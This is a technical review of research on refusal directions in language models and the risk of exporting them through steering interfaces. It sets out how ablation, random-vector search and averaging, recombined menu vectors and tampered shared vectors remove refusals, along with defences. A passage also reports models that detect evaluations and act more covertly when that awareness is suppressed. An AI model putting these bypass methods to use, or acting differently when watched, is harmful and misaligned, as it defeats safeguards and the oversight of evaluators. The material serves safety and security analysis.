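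Wang and colleagues also report that distinct directions gave comparable control, but their evidence for this is weaker. They extracted directions by averaging the differences between harmful and harmless activations, by singular value decomposition, and by principal component analysis. All three methods worked on Qwen, but only the first two worked on Llama. When the average difference is large, those two tend to return nearly the same vector, and the paper doesn't report the angles between their vectors. Principal component analysis first subtracts the average difference, which is the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues used. This may be why it failed on Llama.

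Ablating the safety direction had little effect when the prompt told the model to refuse everything, even harmless questions. Ablating directions extracted from these refusals worked no better, even five at a time. On Llama, it did not suppress refusals in any of the four test settings, and on Qwen it damaged the coherence of the replies. Refusals that come from an operator's instruction to stay on one subject may therefore survive ablation of an exported safety direction. This is a guess, because Wang and colleagues tested only two small models and a blanket instruction that no working service would use.

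Withholding one vector does little good if another that can remove refusals has already left the enclave, perhaps under a different name. If none has left, withholding still helps, because an attacker who can't read activations has no easy way to find one. Reviewers can't tell whether an outgoing vector removes refusals by measuring its angle to a known refusal direction, since a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.5 may remove almost none and a perpendicular one may remove many. They would have to apply the edit to the model and count the refusals.

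### Recognising harm and refusing

A refusal direction computed in the usual way can mix the model's judgement of harm with its tendency to refuse. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues separated the two by reading harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction and refusal at the last of the template tokens that follow.

Steering provides the causal evidence. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request led models to treat the request as harmful, while adding the refusal direction tended to make them refuse without changing how harmful they judged the request to be. Either effect could lead to a refusal, so Zhao and colleagues also asked the model about the request's harmfulness, wording the question so that a tendency to refuse and a judgement of harm would lead to opposite answers.

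A model's judgement that a request is harmful can persist through a jailbreak, and retraining models to accept harmful requests also had little effect on it. A model can register harm and still answer because refusal depends on a different signal.

*Minionese* describes this as a threshold. A model refuses when the activation's component along the refusal direction exceeds some value τ:

r̂ · x > τ

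Suppose the refusal direction is (1, 0), the harmfulness direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the refusal threshold τ is 1. Two requests produce the activations (1.2, 1.6) and (0.4, 2.2). Both activations have a component of 2 along the harmfulness direction, so a harmfulness probe would give them the same score. Their components along the refusal direction are 1.2 and 0.4, and only the first exceeds τ, so the model refuses the first request and answers the second.

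The benchmark covers 18 languages and three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. With plain translations of harmful requests, the average attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 8% in languages with the most training data to over 70% in those with less. Still, in all but the group of languages with the least data, probes ranked a harmful request above a harmless one at least 85% of the time from the early layers on. In Yoruba and Zulu, the probes approached chance in the late layers, so the model seems to lose the information that a request is harmful. High probe accuracy is consistent with the model detecting harm without this triggering a refusal, but it doesn't prove that this is why the attacks succeeded.

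The harmfulness and refusal directions are also less distinct when both come from the same token. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) computed two directions in each of five open models, one by contrasting harmful with harmless requests and the other by contrasting refused with answered harmful requests. The similarity between them was 0.69 to 0.86. An exported file labelled "harmfulness direction" may therefore work as a refusal direction if its makers read it at the wrong token. Successfully ablating the refusal direction may still leave a harmfulness signal that the provider's own detector can use.

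### Reasoning models

Besides ablating refusal directions, Yamaguchi and colleagues measured how much a reasoning model's chain of thought affects its decision to refuse. They generated five chains for each of 1,946 prompts and five answers for each chain. Answers that followed the same chain were much more alike than answers that shared only a prompt. In GPT-OSS-20B, the chain almost completely determined whether the model refused.

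They then looked at prompts where different chains of thought had led to different outcomes. In a Llama model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of the chain often decided whether the model would refuse, and sentences with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite results. In GPT-OSS-20B, the decision formed more gradually. OpenAI trained that model to reason about safety policies in its chain of thought, while the other three models in the study learned by imitation and had no such training. GPT-OSS-20B is probably the closest of the four to a leading commercial system, though one model is weak evidence for a comparison.

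Where a model decides to refuse affects which vector is more useful. Directions taken from the end of the prompt generally had low similarity to those taken from the chain of thought. On the 24 prompts that all four models normally refuse, the DeepSeek-trained Llama had an average compliance score of 0.89 out of 1 when the chain-of-thought direction was ablated and 0.29 when the end-of-prompt direction was ablated. On a Qwen model with the same teacher, ablating the end-of-prompt direction gave a somewhat higher score than ablating the chain-of-thought direction, 0.82 against 0.71. Someone who received one of the two vectors could not know in advance whether it was the more useful one.

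Ablation also caused the relative loss of 5 to 30% on reasoning tests mentioned earlier. The tests covered competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and hard reasoning puzzles, and scores fell in all but two of the twelve comparisons. A relative drop of 20% would lower a score of 50 to 40. Yamaguchi and colleagues suspect that the refusal direction is partly entangled with general abilities. The older chat models were given different, mostly easier tests, so their smaller losses are not strictly comparable. An attacker who wants help with a long technical problem would still be working with a weakened model.

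### Agents

An agent can do harm through its actions as well as its words. Gupta and colleagues gave five models access to tools for finance, healthcare, education and law, such as functions for placing trades or retrieving patient records. They wrote each request in a chat version and in versions that invited the model to use the tools. They inspected the tool calls without carrying them out, and counted a call as unsafe if it broke one of 20 fixed rules, for example by asking for protected data or leaving out a required authorisation.

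How often a model refused in chat was a poor predictor of how it behaved with tools. The first two columns of the table show how often each model refused harmful requests in chat and how often it made an unsafe tool call in response to the same requests.

| Model | Refused in chat (%) | Of these, unsafe with tools (%) | Unsafe calls prevented by restoring the signal (%) | Prevented through a safer call (%) |
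|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75 | 52 | 24 | 9 |
| Mistral 7B | 44 | 29 | 20 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 76 | 23 | 13 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63 | 13 | 90 | 3 |
| Command R 7B | 67 | 10 | 34 | 6 |

The refusal direction explains part of this. In four of the five models, activations extended less far along it when tools were available, and in all five a low value predicted an unsafe call fairly well. To find out whether the low value caused the unsafe calls, Gupta and colleagues restored it. If a is the component along r̂ in the chat version, the edit is

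x′ = x + (a − r̂ · x) r̂

which changes only that component. The last two columns show the results. Except on Gemma, most unsafe calls survived, and where the edit did prevent one, the model usually made no call at all. Among the calls that the models still made, 80 to 96% were unsafe. The direction seems to influence whether a model acts more than how safely it acts.

An attacker would make the opposite edit, ablating the refusal direction, but this gave little advantage. On Command R, it raised the share of harmful requests that led to an unsafe call from 12% to 18%. The increase on Mistral, from 32.5% to 35%, was within the margin of error. On Qwen3-14B, ablation made attacks less effective, lowering the share from 46% to 23.5%.

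These results probably understate what a well-chosen direction could do. Gupta and colleagues took each direction from the layer where the difference between the averages was largest, which tended to be close to the output, in a range that Arditi and colleagues had excluded. They measured how far each ablation shifted the model's predictions on ordinary requests. Only Command R's direction stayed under the limit of 0.1 that Arditi and colleagues had set. Qwen's reached 1.59 and Gemma's 11.34, and ablation made both models refuse more often in chat. In Command R, which is therefore the fairest test, chat refusals fell from 68% to 33%, while unsafe tool calls rose by six percentage points. On this evidence, a good direction can remove half of a model's chat refusals but add only modestly to its harmful actions, many of which it would have taken anyway.

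### Languages with little training data

Earlier work reported that a refusal direction computed in one language removes refusals in others almost perfectly if the model refuses reliably in the first language. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-14B in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The unedited model complied with about 5% of harmful requests in English, 25% in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik.

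Where compliance starts at 92%, even a perfect vector can add only eight points. Ivanova therefore reports the share of the remaining room that an ablation used up:

Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

A score of 1 means the edit removed every remaining refusal. The English direction scored close to 1 in most cases and raised compliance in Belarusian from 24% to 99%. The Belarusian direction raised compliance in English to 93%, but scored only 0.13 on Bashkir. Directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik prompts removed few refusals in any language. The Tajik direction scored 0.00 on Tajik, and ablating the Bashkir direction lowered compliance in Bashkir from 88% to 72%.

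A likely reason is that the model hardly distinguishes harmful from harmless requests in Tajik and Bashkir. Ivanova measured how cleanly the activations for the two kinds of request separate, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and found 0.36 for English, 0.17 for Belarusian, 0.07 for Tajik and 0.05 for Bashkir. If the two groups of activations overlap, the difference between their averages is mostly noise. Adding the English direction restored some refusals, but the model still complied with 41% of harmful requests in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik.

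These results come from one model of moderate size, but they show that a weak direction does not imply a safe model. A vector adds almost no risk in Tajik because anyone who can write the language can already get past this model's refusals without one. The English vector is the one worth protecting, because it works on nearly every language in which the model still refuses.

### Training against ablation

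Developers can try to train a model to keep refusing harmful requests even when its refusal direction is ablated. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Do and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that ablates the direction while the model processes harmful requests in training, so the model has to learn to refuse without it. The training data also includes ordinary requests to discourage the model from refusing everything. The method recomputes the direction during training because the model changes as it learns. The three open models tested became considerably more robust against a wide range of attacks.

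Ablation still succeeded a tenth of the time on the adversarially trained Llama-3-8B that Young cites, and the method trains against only one direction at a time. If cones of directions control refusal, an attacker may find one that the training missed. Anyone with the weights can also train the refusals away. For a closed model, though, retraining might make a leaked vector much less effective.

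A stock refusal depends on the first few words of the reply. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) trained models on longer refusals that begin with a neutral overview of the topic, then decline, and then explain why. This should spread the refusal over many tokens, so that no single direction at the start of the reply controls it. They tested Llama-2 7B and two Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Ablation lowered the refusal rates of the retrained models by at most 10%, compared with 70 to 80% for the originals. Training on reasons may also reduce needless refusals. Joad and colleagues cite work in which it did so without making models less safe.

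The defence is less certain to work against an attacker who adapts to it. GPT-OSS-20B also spreads its decision over a long chain of thought, but ablating a direction averaged over that whole chain still removed nearly all of its refusals. A similar average over the longer refusals might work against the retrained models. The opening overview is also a weak point, because the model starts to discuss the topic before it declines.

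Rank-one safety injection, which the same group describes in *Turning the Spell Around* (2025), involves no training. It reverses the weight edit that removes refusals. To every matrix W that writes to the residual stream it adds a term that pushes the output towards the refusal direction, which one can write as

W′ = W + r̂uᵀ

where the vector u sets how strongly each input contributes. The tests showed more refusals of harmful requests, as scored by the classifier Llama Guard 3, and little change on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The method also restored refusals in models from which others had removed them.

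It doesn't protect against ablation of the same direction, though, as a line of algebra shows. Since r̂ has length one, r̂ᵀr̂ = 1, and therefore

W′ − r̂r̂ᵀW′ = W + r̂uᵀ − r̂r̂ᵀW − r̂uᵀ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

Ablation cancels the added term, so the result is exactly what ablating the original weights would have produced. The injection may help against adversarial prompts, because they have to overcome a stronger signal. It does not protect against an attacker who has the exported vector and an interface that can ablate it.

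### Removing a refusal and supplying an ability

A model may decline because its training discourages an answer or because it has no answer to give. Ablation can produce a real answer only in the first case. Son and colleagues' prompts about fictional people and documents illustrate the second. If an edit suppressed the refusal to give a telephone number for someone who doesn't exist, the model would have to invent one. A model without access to a camera cannot describe what is in front of it, even after ablation.

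Scores that count refusals do not distinguish a confident fabrication from a correct answer, because neither is a refusal. Joad and colleagues used a classifier that judges whether a reply refuses, and they derived their mixed direction partly from requests that the model cannot fulfil. Some of the direction's apparent success may therefore consist of fabricated answers. The same problem arises with harmful requests on difficult subjects, where a model may produce fluent instructions that would fail in practice.

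What an agent can do also depends on which tools its operator has connected. A vector may make a model more likely to request a wire transfer, but it cannot create the transfer function or supply a valid authorisation. To learn what an exported direction gives an attacker, reviewers would need to measure how many refusals it removes and, separately, how well the edited model performs the task. They can use harmless tasks of similar difficulty for part of the second measurement, which would also reveal the kind of loss that Yamaguchi and colleagues found.

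## Using an exported direction through a steering interface

How much an exported refusal direction adds through a steering interface depends on which vectors the interface accepts and what it sends back.

### Four designs

In the most permissive design, the user uploads any vector, the service adds it to the activations or ablates it, and the user receives only text. An exported refusal direction can be used here without modification. If the service offers only addition, the user can subtract the direction instead of ablating it, though this disrupts the model's other behaviour more. A user without the exported direction would have to search for one by trial and error, submitting vectors and reading the replies.

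If the service also returns activations, the user can compute a refusal direction without the exported file. The file then saves some work and spares the user from sending a large batch of harmful requests, which the provider might notice.

A provider can instead offer a menu of named vectors that it has tested, such as one for a formal tone, and let users set the strength. Nobody can upload an exported direction to such a service, but a user may be able to rebuild it from the menu. Suppose the menu contains m₁ = (1, 0) and m₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and the exported direction is (0, 1). Then

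1.25m₂ − 0.75m₁ = (0.75, 1) − (0.75, 0) = (0, 1)

so a mixture of two permitted vectors equals the forbidden one. A sparse autoencoder usually has more features than the activations have dimensions, and mixtures of that many vectors can normally produce any direction at all. The user must know the coordinates of the menu's vectors and be free to mix them, so limiting each user to one entry at a time closes the gap.

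In the strictest design, the provider fixes both the vector and its strength. Users can only send prompts, so they cannot enter the exported direction.

| Design | What the user can do without the export | What the export adds |
|---|---|---|
| Any vector, text returned | Search blindly for a vector | A vector that works at once |
| Any vector, activations also returned | Compute a refusal direction | Saved time and fewer suspicious requests |
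| Menu of vetted vectors | Try entries and mixtures | Nothing, unless the user can rebuild the direction from the menu |
| Fixed vector and strength | Send prompts | Nothing through the interface |

The table supports the earlier claim that an exported direction is most useful to someone who can edit activations but not read them. This assumes that blind search rarely succeeds and that vectors made for other purposes don't affect refusals. Experiments on open models cast doubt on both assumptions.

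### Interfaces that exist

*Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) lists the ways people already share and apply steering vectors. The program llama.cpp, which runs open models on a user's computer, has a standard option for loading a downloaded vector. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, hosts ready-made vectors for Llama-3, Mistral-Large and other open models. Goodfire's Ember is a paid service that steers two hosted Llama models using sparse-autoencoder features, and Goodfire has published the autoencoders it uses.

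None of the interfaces on that list steers a closed model, and the documented cases of steering closed models took place inside the companies that own them. An exported direction would add little on the open models, because anyone can download their weights. Ember comes closest to a closed model with a menu, since its customers steer a model that runs on someone else's machines.

### Searching without a refusal direction

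In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) tested steering with vectors that were not chosen for their effect on refusal. They added each of 1,000 random directions to the activations of three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters while the models responded to the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. Without steering, the models refused every request. The steering was weak enough that Llama-3.1-8B lost less than 1% on MMLU.

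Another language model, Qwen3-8B, labeled the replies as harmful or safe, counting incoherent ones as safe. People reviewed 100 replies labeled harmful and agreed with 94 of those labels. They did not review replies labeled safe, so the true rates may be higher than reported.

A random vector paired with a random request produced a harmful answer 4.6% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B and 3.8% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B. Across models and requests, the rate ranged from 1% to 13%. On Llama, 387 of the 1,000 vectors produced harmful answers to at least five requests.

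Korznikov and colleagues then replaced the random vectors with 1,000 features from Goodfire's autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B. The average success rate over all requests was again 4.6%. On one request they studied in more detail, though, features did 1 to 4 percentage points better than random vectors. 817 of the features got at least one harmful request answered. The most effective feature, which represents modal verbs such as "might", got 35 of the 100 requests answered.

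The 30 most harmful features had an average cosine similarity of only 0.027 with the refusal direction, so closeness to that direction does not explain their effect. Two random directions in Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of about ±0.016 (1/√4096). A reviewer who screened vectors by their angle to the refusal direction would have passed all 30.

The effect also appeared on a commercial service, Goodfire's public interface. With the default settings, steering with a feature labelled "brand identity" led Llama-3.1-8B to write a scam email and other harmful texts, often after a disclaimer that it would not. Korznikov and colleagues selected these examples and give no success rate for the service.

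A random vector that works on one request usually fails on most others. Korznikov and colleagues averaged 20 random vectors that had each got the same request answered, and tested the result on the 99 remaining requests. On Falcon3-7B, the success rate rose from 5.7% for random vectors to 63.4% for the average. On Llama-3.1-70B, it roughly doubled, to 50.4%. Averaging weakened the attack on Qwen2.5-32B, so the method is not reliable. The method requires only an interface that accepts vectors and returns text, and finding the 20 vectors usually took a few hundred trials. The researchers chose the steering strength that had the greatest effect, so the steered models may have lost more of their other abilities than in the main experiment.

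A plausible explanation, which the experiment did not test, is that the successful vectors share a small useful component. Suppose each has a component c along some helpful direction and is otherwise random. Averaging n of them keeps c but shrinks the random part by a factor of about √n. After rescaling to length one, the component is

c / √(c² + (1 − c²)/n)

With c = 0.02 and n = 20, this is about 0.09, more than four times as large as c. Blind search can thus combine many nearly useless vectors into a useful one without reading any activations.

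### Vectors made from harmless data

Random vectors are an artificial case, since a provider would normally steer a model to make it more useful. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied two vectors with that purpose on Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Gemma 7B. To make a "compliance" vector, they paired 100 harmless instructions with the opening of a refusal and the opening of a helpful answer, found the direction that separated the two, and pointed it towards helpfulness. The result is a kind of refusal direction with its sign reversed, computed without any harmful requests. They made the other vector by comparing prompts with and without an instruction to answer in JSON, a format for structured data.

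Both vectors worked as intended. On Gemma, the compliance vector lowered refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 69% to 81%. But both also made the models answer more harmful requests. Xiong and colleagues measured this with 400 HarmBench requests and the benchmark's standard classifier, using the unsteered models as the control. The compliance vector raised the attack success rate on Llama-3 8B from 2% to 38.5%, and the JSON vector raised it on Llama-2 7B from 0% to 11.5%. Some of the JSON vector's effect may come from disturbing the activations in any direction, since random vectors can also increase harmful compliance.

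The vectors also made prompt attacks more effective. The table gives success rates in percent for three automated attacks on Llama-2 7B. Each attack repeatedly revises a request based on the model's replies.

| Prompt attack | Requests | No vector | JSON vector | Compliance vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combines several persuasion strategies | 400 | 77 | 88.75 | 95 |
| Refines one prompt repeatedly | 50 | 10 | 14 | 20 |
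| Explores a tree of prompts | 50 | 20 | 26 | 34 |

With 50 requests, a rise from 10% to 14% is two more successes, so the smaller differences in the lower rows are weak evidence. The provider in this experiment applied the vector to everyone, so the attackers had no control over it. A service with a fixed vector can therefore block the exported direction and still be less safe than the same model without steering.

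Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, audited a wider range of vectors on six open models, from Qwen2.5 3B to Qwen2.5 32B. They made nine vectors per model from multiple-choice questions about traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. For each question, they subtracted the activation at an answer without the trait from the activation at an answer with it. They then gave each model the harmful requests in JailbreakBench while steering it in both directions at several strengths, with zero strength as the control. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each reply was safe, harmful or incomprehensible, and they excluded incomprehensible replies from the success rate.

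Their most striking case is Qwen 14B. The unsteered model answered 4% of the harmful requests. Steering it towards self-awareness raised this to 42%, and adding a simple prompt attack, which puts fixed wording around the request, raised it to 80%. This case is atypical. Without a prompt attack, steering usually changed the success rate by less than 15 percentage points, and the average change on Qwen 14B across all vectors and strengths was 3.3 points. Each result comes from a single run.

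Working out how much the vector added to the prompt attack requires the success rate of the prompt attack alone, which is not among the three numbers. Li and colleagues report 57 points as the largest increase from steering in any setting. If that maximum covers this case, the prompt attack alone must have reached at least 23%.

Some vectors made the models safer, though no one could have predicted which ones from the names of the traits. Steering towards coordination with other AI systems lowered the success rate of attacks. Steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights did too, but it also made the models refuse more harmless requests. Reversing the sign of a vector roughly reversed its effect.

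Similarity to the refusal direction predicted the effects of these vectors well, unlike those of the autoencoder features. In five of the six models, it explained at least 85% of the variation in how strongly the vectors affected one of the prompt attacks, though there were only nine vectors per model. Li and colleagues then removed the component along the refusal direction from every vector and repeated the tests. In the five larger models, the average change in success rate shrank by only 15 to 25%. Similarity to a refusal direction can thus indicate which vectors are dangerous even if it is not the main reason they are dangerous. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal involves further directions, or that later layers restore the removed component.

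### Why prompts and vectors reinforce each other

The threshold account of refusal described earlier helps explain why a vector that does little by itself can make a prompt attack much stronger. In the version Xiong and colleagues use, adding αv to the activation changes the score by α(w · v), where w is a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests. Suppose the model refuses when the score is above 1, and a harmful request scores 1.6. A prompt attack that lowers the score by 0.3 fails on its own, and so does a vector that lowers it by 0.5. Together they lower it to 0.8, and the model answers.

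Xiong and colleagues found some support for this inside the models. Simple probes could distinguish harmful from harmless requests at every layer. In a two-dimensional map of activations from a late layer, 60.8% of harmful requests crossed to the harmless side under the compliance vector and 58.2% under the JSON vector. Such maps distort distances, so the percentages are only illustrative. The steered and unsteered models also differed most in their predictions for the first few words of a reply, where refusals normally begin.

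The threshold account also fits the results of Li and colleagues, in which steering typically changed success rates by less than 15 points on plain requests but often by more than 30 under prompt attacks. It does not explain why features orthogonal to the refusal direction had any effect in the experiments of Korznikov and colleagues. Those features either acted on another direction that matters for refusal or disrupted the later computations that produce it.

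### Comparison with a true refusal direction

Few of these studies tested a true refusal direction as an attack alongside their own vectors, so the comparison must use results from different experiments. Llama-2 7B is the closest match, because Arditi and colleagues also used HarmBench requests and the HarmBench classifier. The JSON vector's 11.5% is about half of ablation's result with the default system prompt and about a seventh of its result without one.

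On Llama-3 8B, ablating the refusal direction made about 85% of replies to JailbreakBench unsafe. The compliance vector reached 38.5% on HarmBench, a different set of requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best autoencoder feature succeeded on 35% of JailbreakBench requests and the average random vector on 4.6%. The judges also differed, but that is unlikely to explain gaps this large. A true refusal direction works on most requests at the first attempt, while the other vectors work on fewer than half.

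An exported direction can add less when the baseline is blind search or a prompt attack. On Llama-3.1-70B, blind search produced a vector with a success rate of 50.4%, so a perfect exported direction could add at most 49.6 points. On Llama-2 7B, the best prompt attack alone reached 77%, which left at most 23 points to gain, and the compliance vector gained 18 of them.

The export therefore does matter most where users can submit vectors but not read activations, but its advantage is smaller than a comparison with plain requests would suggest. The advantage could be larger on a leading closed model if that model resists prompt attacks better than Llama-2 and random vectors rarely succeed on it, because the attacker would then have weaker alternatives. Averaging failed on Qwen2.5-32B, so an attacker can't count on blind search.

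### What a vector's label leaves out

The vectors discussed so far weakened refusals by accident. Aidakhmetov and colleagues showed that someone can build this effect into a shared vector on purpose by making small changes to the example texts that others use to compute it. They tested vectors for writing in Spanish, French, lower case or bold type on two open models, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Three language models judged the replies to 100 harmful requests by majority vote.

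The altered vectors had success rates of 20 to 55%. The unaltered versions, at the same strengths, stayed below 11% in seven of the eight combinations of model and style. In those seven, the altered vectors produced the advertised style on harmless prompts about as reliably as the unaltered ones, so a user who tested a "Spanish" vector on such prompts would have seen Spanish and found nothing wrong.

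Checking the source texts did not help much either. When asked to look for harmful or manipulated entries, Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged only 17 of 960 altered texts. Recomputing the vector from the texts would not reveal the tampering, because the file would match the altered texts. Steering components can also hide interventions in other ways. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) considers a threat in which the intervention sits inside a distributed autoencoder.

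An exported vector can also affect refusals when nobody exporting it intends harm. For example, an enclave might let a researcher train a copy of the closed model on a narrow task, and the researcher might ask to export the average change in activations. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, made such a vector by training Qwen3.5-27B to write insecure code and subtracting the original model's activations from the trained model's on the same prompts. An export form could truthfully describe this file as a vector for a coding style. But when they added it to the original model, the model gave harmful answers in all 16 categories of request tested, most of them unrelated to programming, while the unsteered model almost never did. GPT-4o-mini judged the replies, and only coherent ones counted as harmful.

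### Steerable endpoints for evaluators

Outside evaluators want to steer closed models because models can increasingly detect tests, an ability known as evaluation awareness. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Apollo Research and AVERI, an institute concerned with AI auditing, described this problem and proposed a remedy in a joint post in May 2026.

Part of their evidence comes from an experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI on the model o3. When the experimenters removed passages about being tested from the model's written reasoning, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. But editing the text can't remove awareness that the model never writes down. Using probes and a method that translates activations into words, Anthropic found unwritten evaluation awareness in Mythos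 Preview at a rate of 6.5%, and written awareness at 0.8%.

Steering can address evaluation awareness that a model does not put in writing. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic suppressed internal vectors related to evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and saw some increase in certain forms of misaligned behaviour. Apollo Research and AVERI conclude that companies that use such vectors in their own safety tests should give outside evaluators an endpoint with equivalent functions. They would exempt companies that can show this access is unnecessary or an alternative works equally well. They expect that such sensitive work could take place in isolated environments.

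The provider could meet this request by keeping the vector and letting evaluators switch it on at a few strengths, which is close to the strictest of the four designs. Evaluators would then have to trust the provider's account of what the vector does. To test that account, they could ask to read activations and check whether the vector tracks signs of a test. Reading activations would also let them compute a refusal direction, but that risk seems acceptable for a small group of known evaluators in an isolated environment.

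Evaluators would also need to test random vectors of the same length as a control. Random vectors can make a model comply with harmful requests, so a rise in bad behaviour after steering doesn't prove that the model had been behaving well because it recognised the test. Evaluators can't run this control on an endpoint that offers only the provider's own vector, so the provider would need to offer random ones too.

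### Safeguards on the provider's side

The safety of a vetted menu depends on how well its entries were tested. Korznikov and colleagues consider thorough screening impractical, because a feature that is harmless on one set of requests may not be on another. That is a fair conclusion for a menu of thousands of features, especially if users may combine them, since a menu of 1,000 has 499,500 possible pairs. But a provider with ten vectors could test each one on several hundred harmful requests, with and without prompt attacks. Xiong and colleagues recommend testing the steered model in this way before release, and again whenever the vector, its strength or the steered layers change.

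The provider also has to control the sign of the steering coefficient. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) points out that a direction that improves safety may make a model less safe when someone applies it in reverse. An "extra caution" slider that goes below zero would give users much of what an exported refusal direction offers.

Strength limits help less against an exported direction than against other vectors. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.1 to the refusal direction must be ten times as long to have the same effect along it. A limit that makes most random vectors useless may therefore still allow the true direction to work, which would make the export more valuable relative to other vectors. Strength limits don't apply to ablation, which has no strength setting. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, harmful answers became more common as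 the strength rose and then less common as the text degenerated, so the limit has to be below the range where the model is both coherent and unsafe.

A provider can also remove the part of each submitted vector that lies along the model's refusal direction before adding the vector. This takes little computation and fully blocks users from adding or subtracting the exported direction itself, because nothing of that vector remains. A service that offers ablation would have to apply the same correction to the directions that users want to ablate. Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested the correction on their altered vectors, and it removed 82% of the increase in attack success on average, with little effect on the advertised style. They also tried refusing vectors whose similarity to the direction that suppresses refusal exceeded a set limit. On the one combination of model and style that they tested,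 an attacker who knew the limit was 0.10 regained only 3% of the effect.

Those results are much better than the 15 to 25% that Li and colleagues obtained with the same correction. This is probably because Aidakhmetov and colleagues had tilted their vectors towards the direction that suppresses refusal, so removing that component undid most of the tampering. Ordinary vectors seem to weaken refusals mainly in other ways.

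A provider could look for those routes directly. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) describes learning the component of each steering vector that reduces safety. These components were fairly similar across three behaviours, with cosine similarities of 0.24 to 0.84. A sycophancy vector that was not used in the learning raised attack success on Qwen2.5 7B by 10.6 points. Removing the average of the learned components from that vector reduced the rise to 4.7 points and preserved the vector's intended effect. This is a larger proportional reduction than Li and colleagues achieved, but it comes from one vector on one model.

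An output classifier, a separate model that checks the finished text, works the same way whether the user got a harmful answer by writing a clever prompt, uploading a refusal direction or trying random vectors. It has to check the whole reply, because steered models sometimes began with a disclaimer and then complied. A probe on the model's own activations is less secure, since the user's vector may change the activations that the probe reads. The provider could avoid this by first running the prompt through an unsteered copy of the model.

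Identity checks limit who can attempt misuse, and logging makes misuse easier to trace. Both are better suited to a few dozen evaluators than to a public service, where an attacker can open new accounts. Logs should reveal blind search fairly easily, because it involves hundreds of different vectors and repeated harmful requests. Someone with an exported direction can succeed on the first attempt and leave much less evidence in them. But an enclave's operator can keep a copy of every vector it releases, and the provider can compare the total vector each user applies with those copies. That would catch a user who submits the exported direction unchanged, scales it or rebuilds it from a menu.

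## Carrying a direction over to related models

An attacker who can't use an exported refusal direction on the model it came from may try it on another. Success depends mainly on whether the two models use the same coordinates.

Nothing in training ties any of a model's 4,096 coordinates to a particular meaning. If someone rotates all of a model's activations and adjusts the weights to match, the model gives the same or nearly the same answers, but each concept now lies along a new direction. Two models trained separately start from different random weights, so they end up representing even the same concepts along different directions.

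In a toy example, model A has an average activation of (3, 1) on harmful requests and (1, 1) on harmless ones. Model B's averages are (−1, 3) and (−1, 1). A's refusal direction is (1, 0) and B's is (0, 1). B's activations are A's rotated by 90 degrees, so the two models separate the requests equally well. But ablating A's direction from B's harmful average leaves (0, 3), whose component along B's refusal direction is still 3.

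For two unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions, the expected size of the cosine similarity, ignoring its sign, is

√(2 / (π · 4096)) = 0.012

Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, computed a refusal vector for each of eight independently trained models of about 7 billion parameters, averaging over most of the layers. The 28 pairwise similarities range from −0.018 to 0.031, and their average absolute value is 0.012, which is what random directions would give.

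A refusal direction copied into an unrelated model should act like a random vector. In *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) tested this with a direction from LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in a masked text over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. The direction strongly affected refusals in LLaDA but caused no measurable change in Llama-3-8B.

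### Models that share a starting checkpoint

Fine-tuning starts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the parent model's weights, and trains it further on a narrower set of texts. This usually changes the weights only a little, so much of the parent's coordinate system should survive. Xu and Sheng compared the vectors of seven open models with those of popular versions that other people had derived from them. The table's last column uses the earlier formula 1 − c² to estimate how much of the derived model's refusal component would remain if someone ablated the parent's vector.

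| Change to the parent | Similarity to the parent's vector | Component left after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization (storing weights at lower precision) | 0.97 to 0.99 | 1–7% |
| Adapters (small trained additions to fixed weights) | 0.80 to 0.96 | 8–37% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.68 to 0.93 | 13–54% |
| Merging with another model | 0.67 to 0.79 | 38–55% |
| None (independently trained models) | −0.02 to 0.03 | over 99% |

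The last column is a rough guide, because Xu and Sheng did not steer with their vectors or select them for their effect on refusals. The first row still matters for enclaves, because a service may run a compressed copy of the model that researchers studied at full precision, and compression barely changes the vector.

Training a model on another model's answers does not seem to give it the other model's coordinates. Xu and Sheng's comparison included a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, and its vector had similarities of 0.53 to 0.63 with those of most other Llama descendants. An open model trained on a closed model's answers would therefore probably keep its original coordinates.

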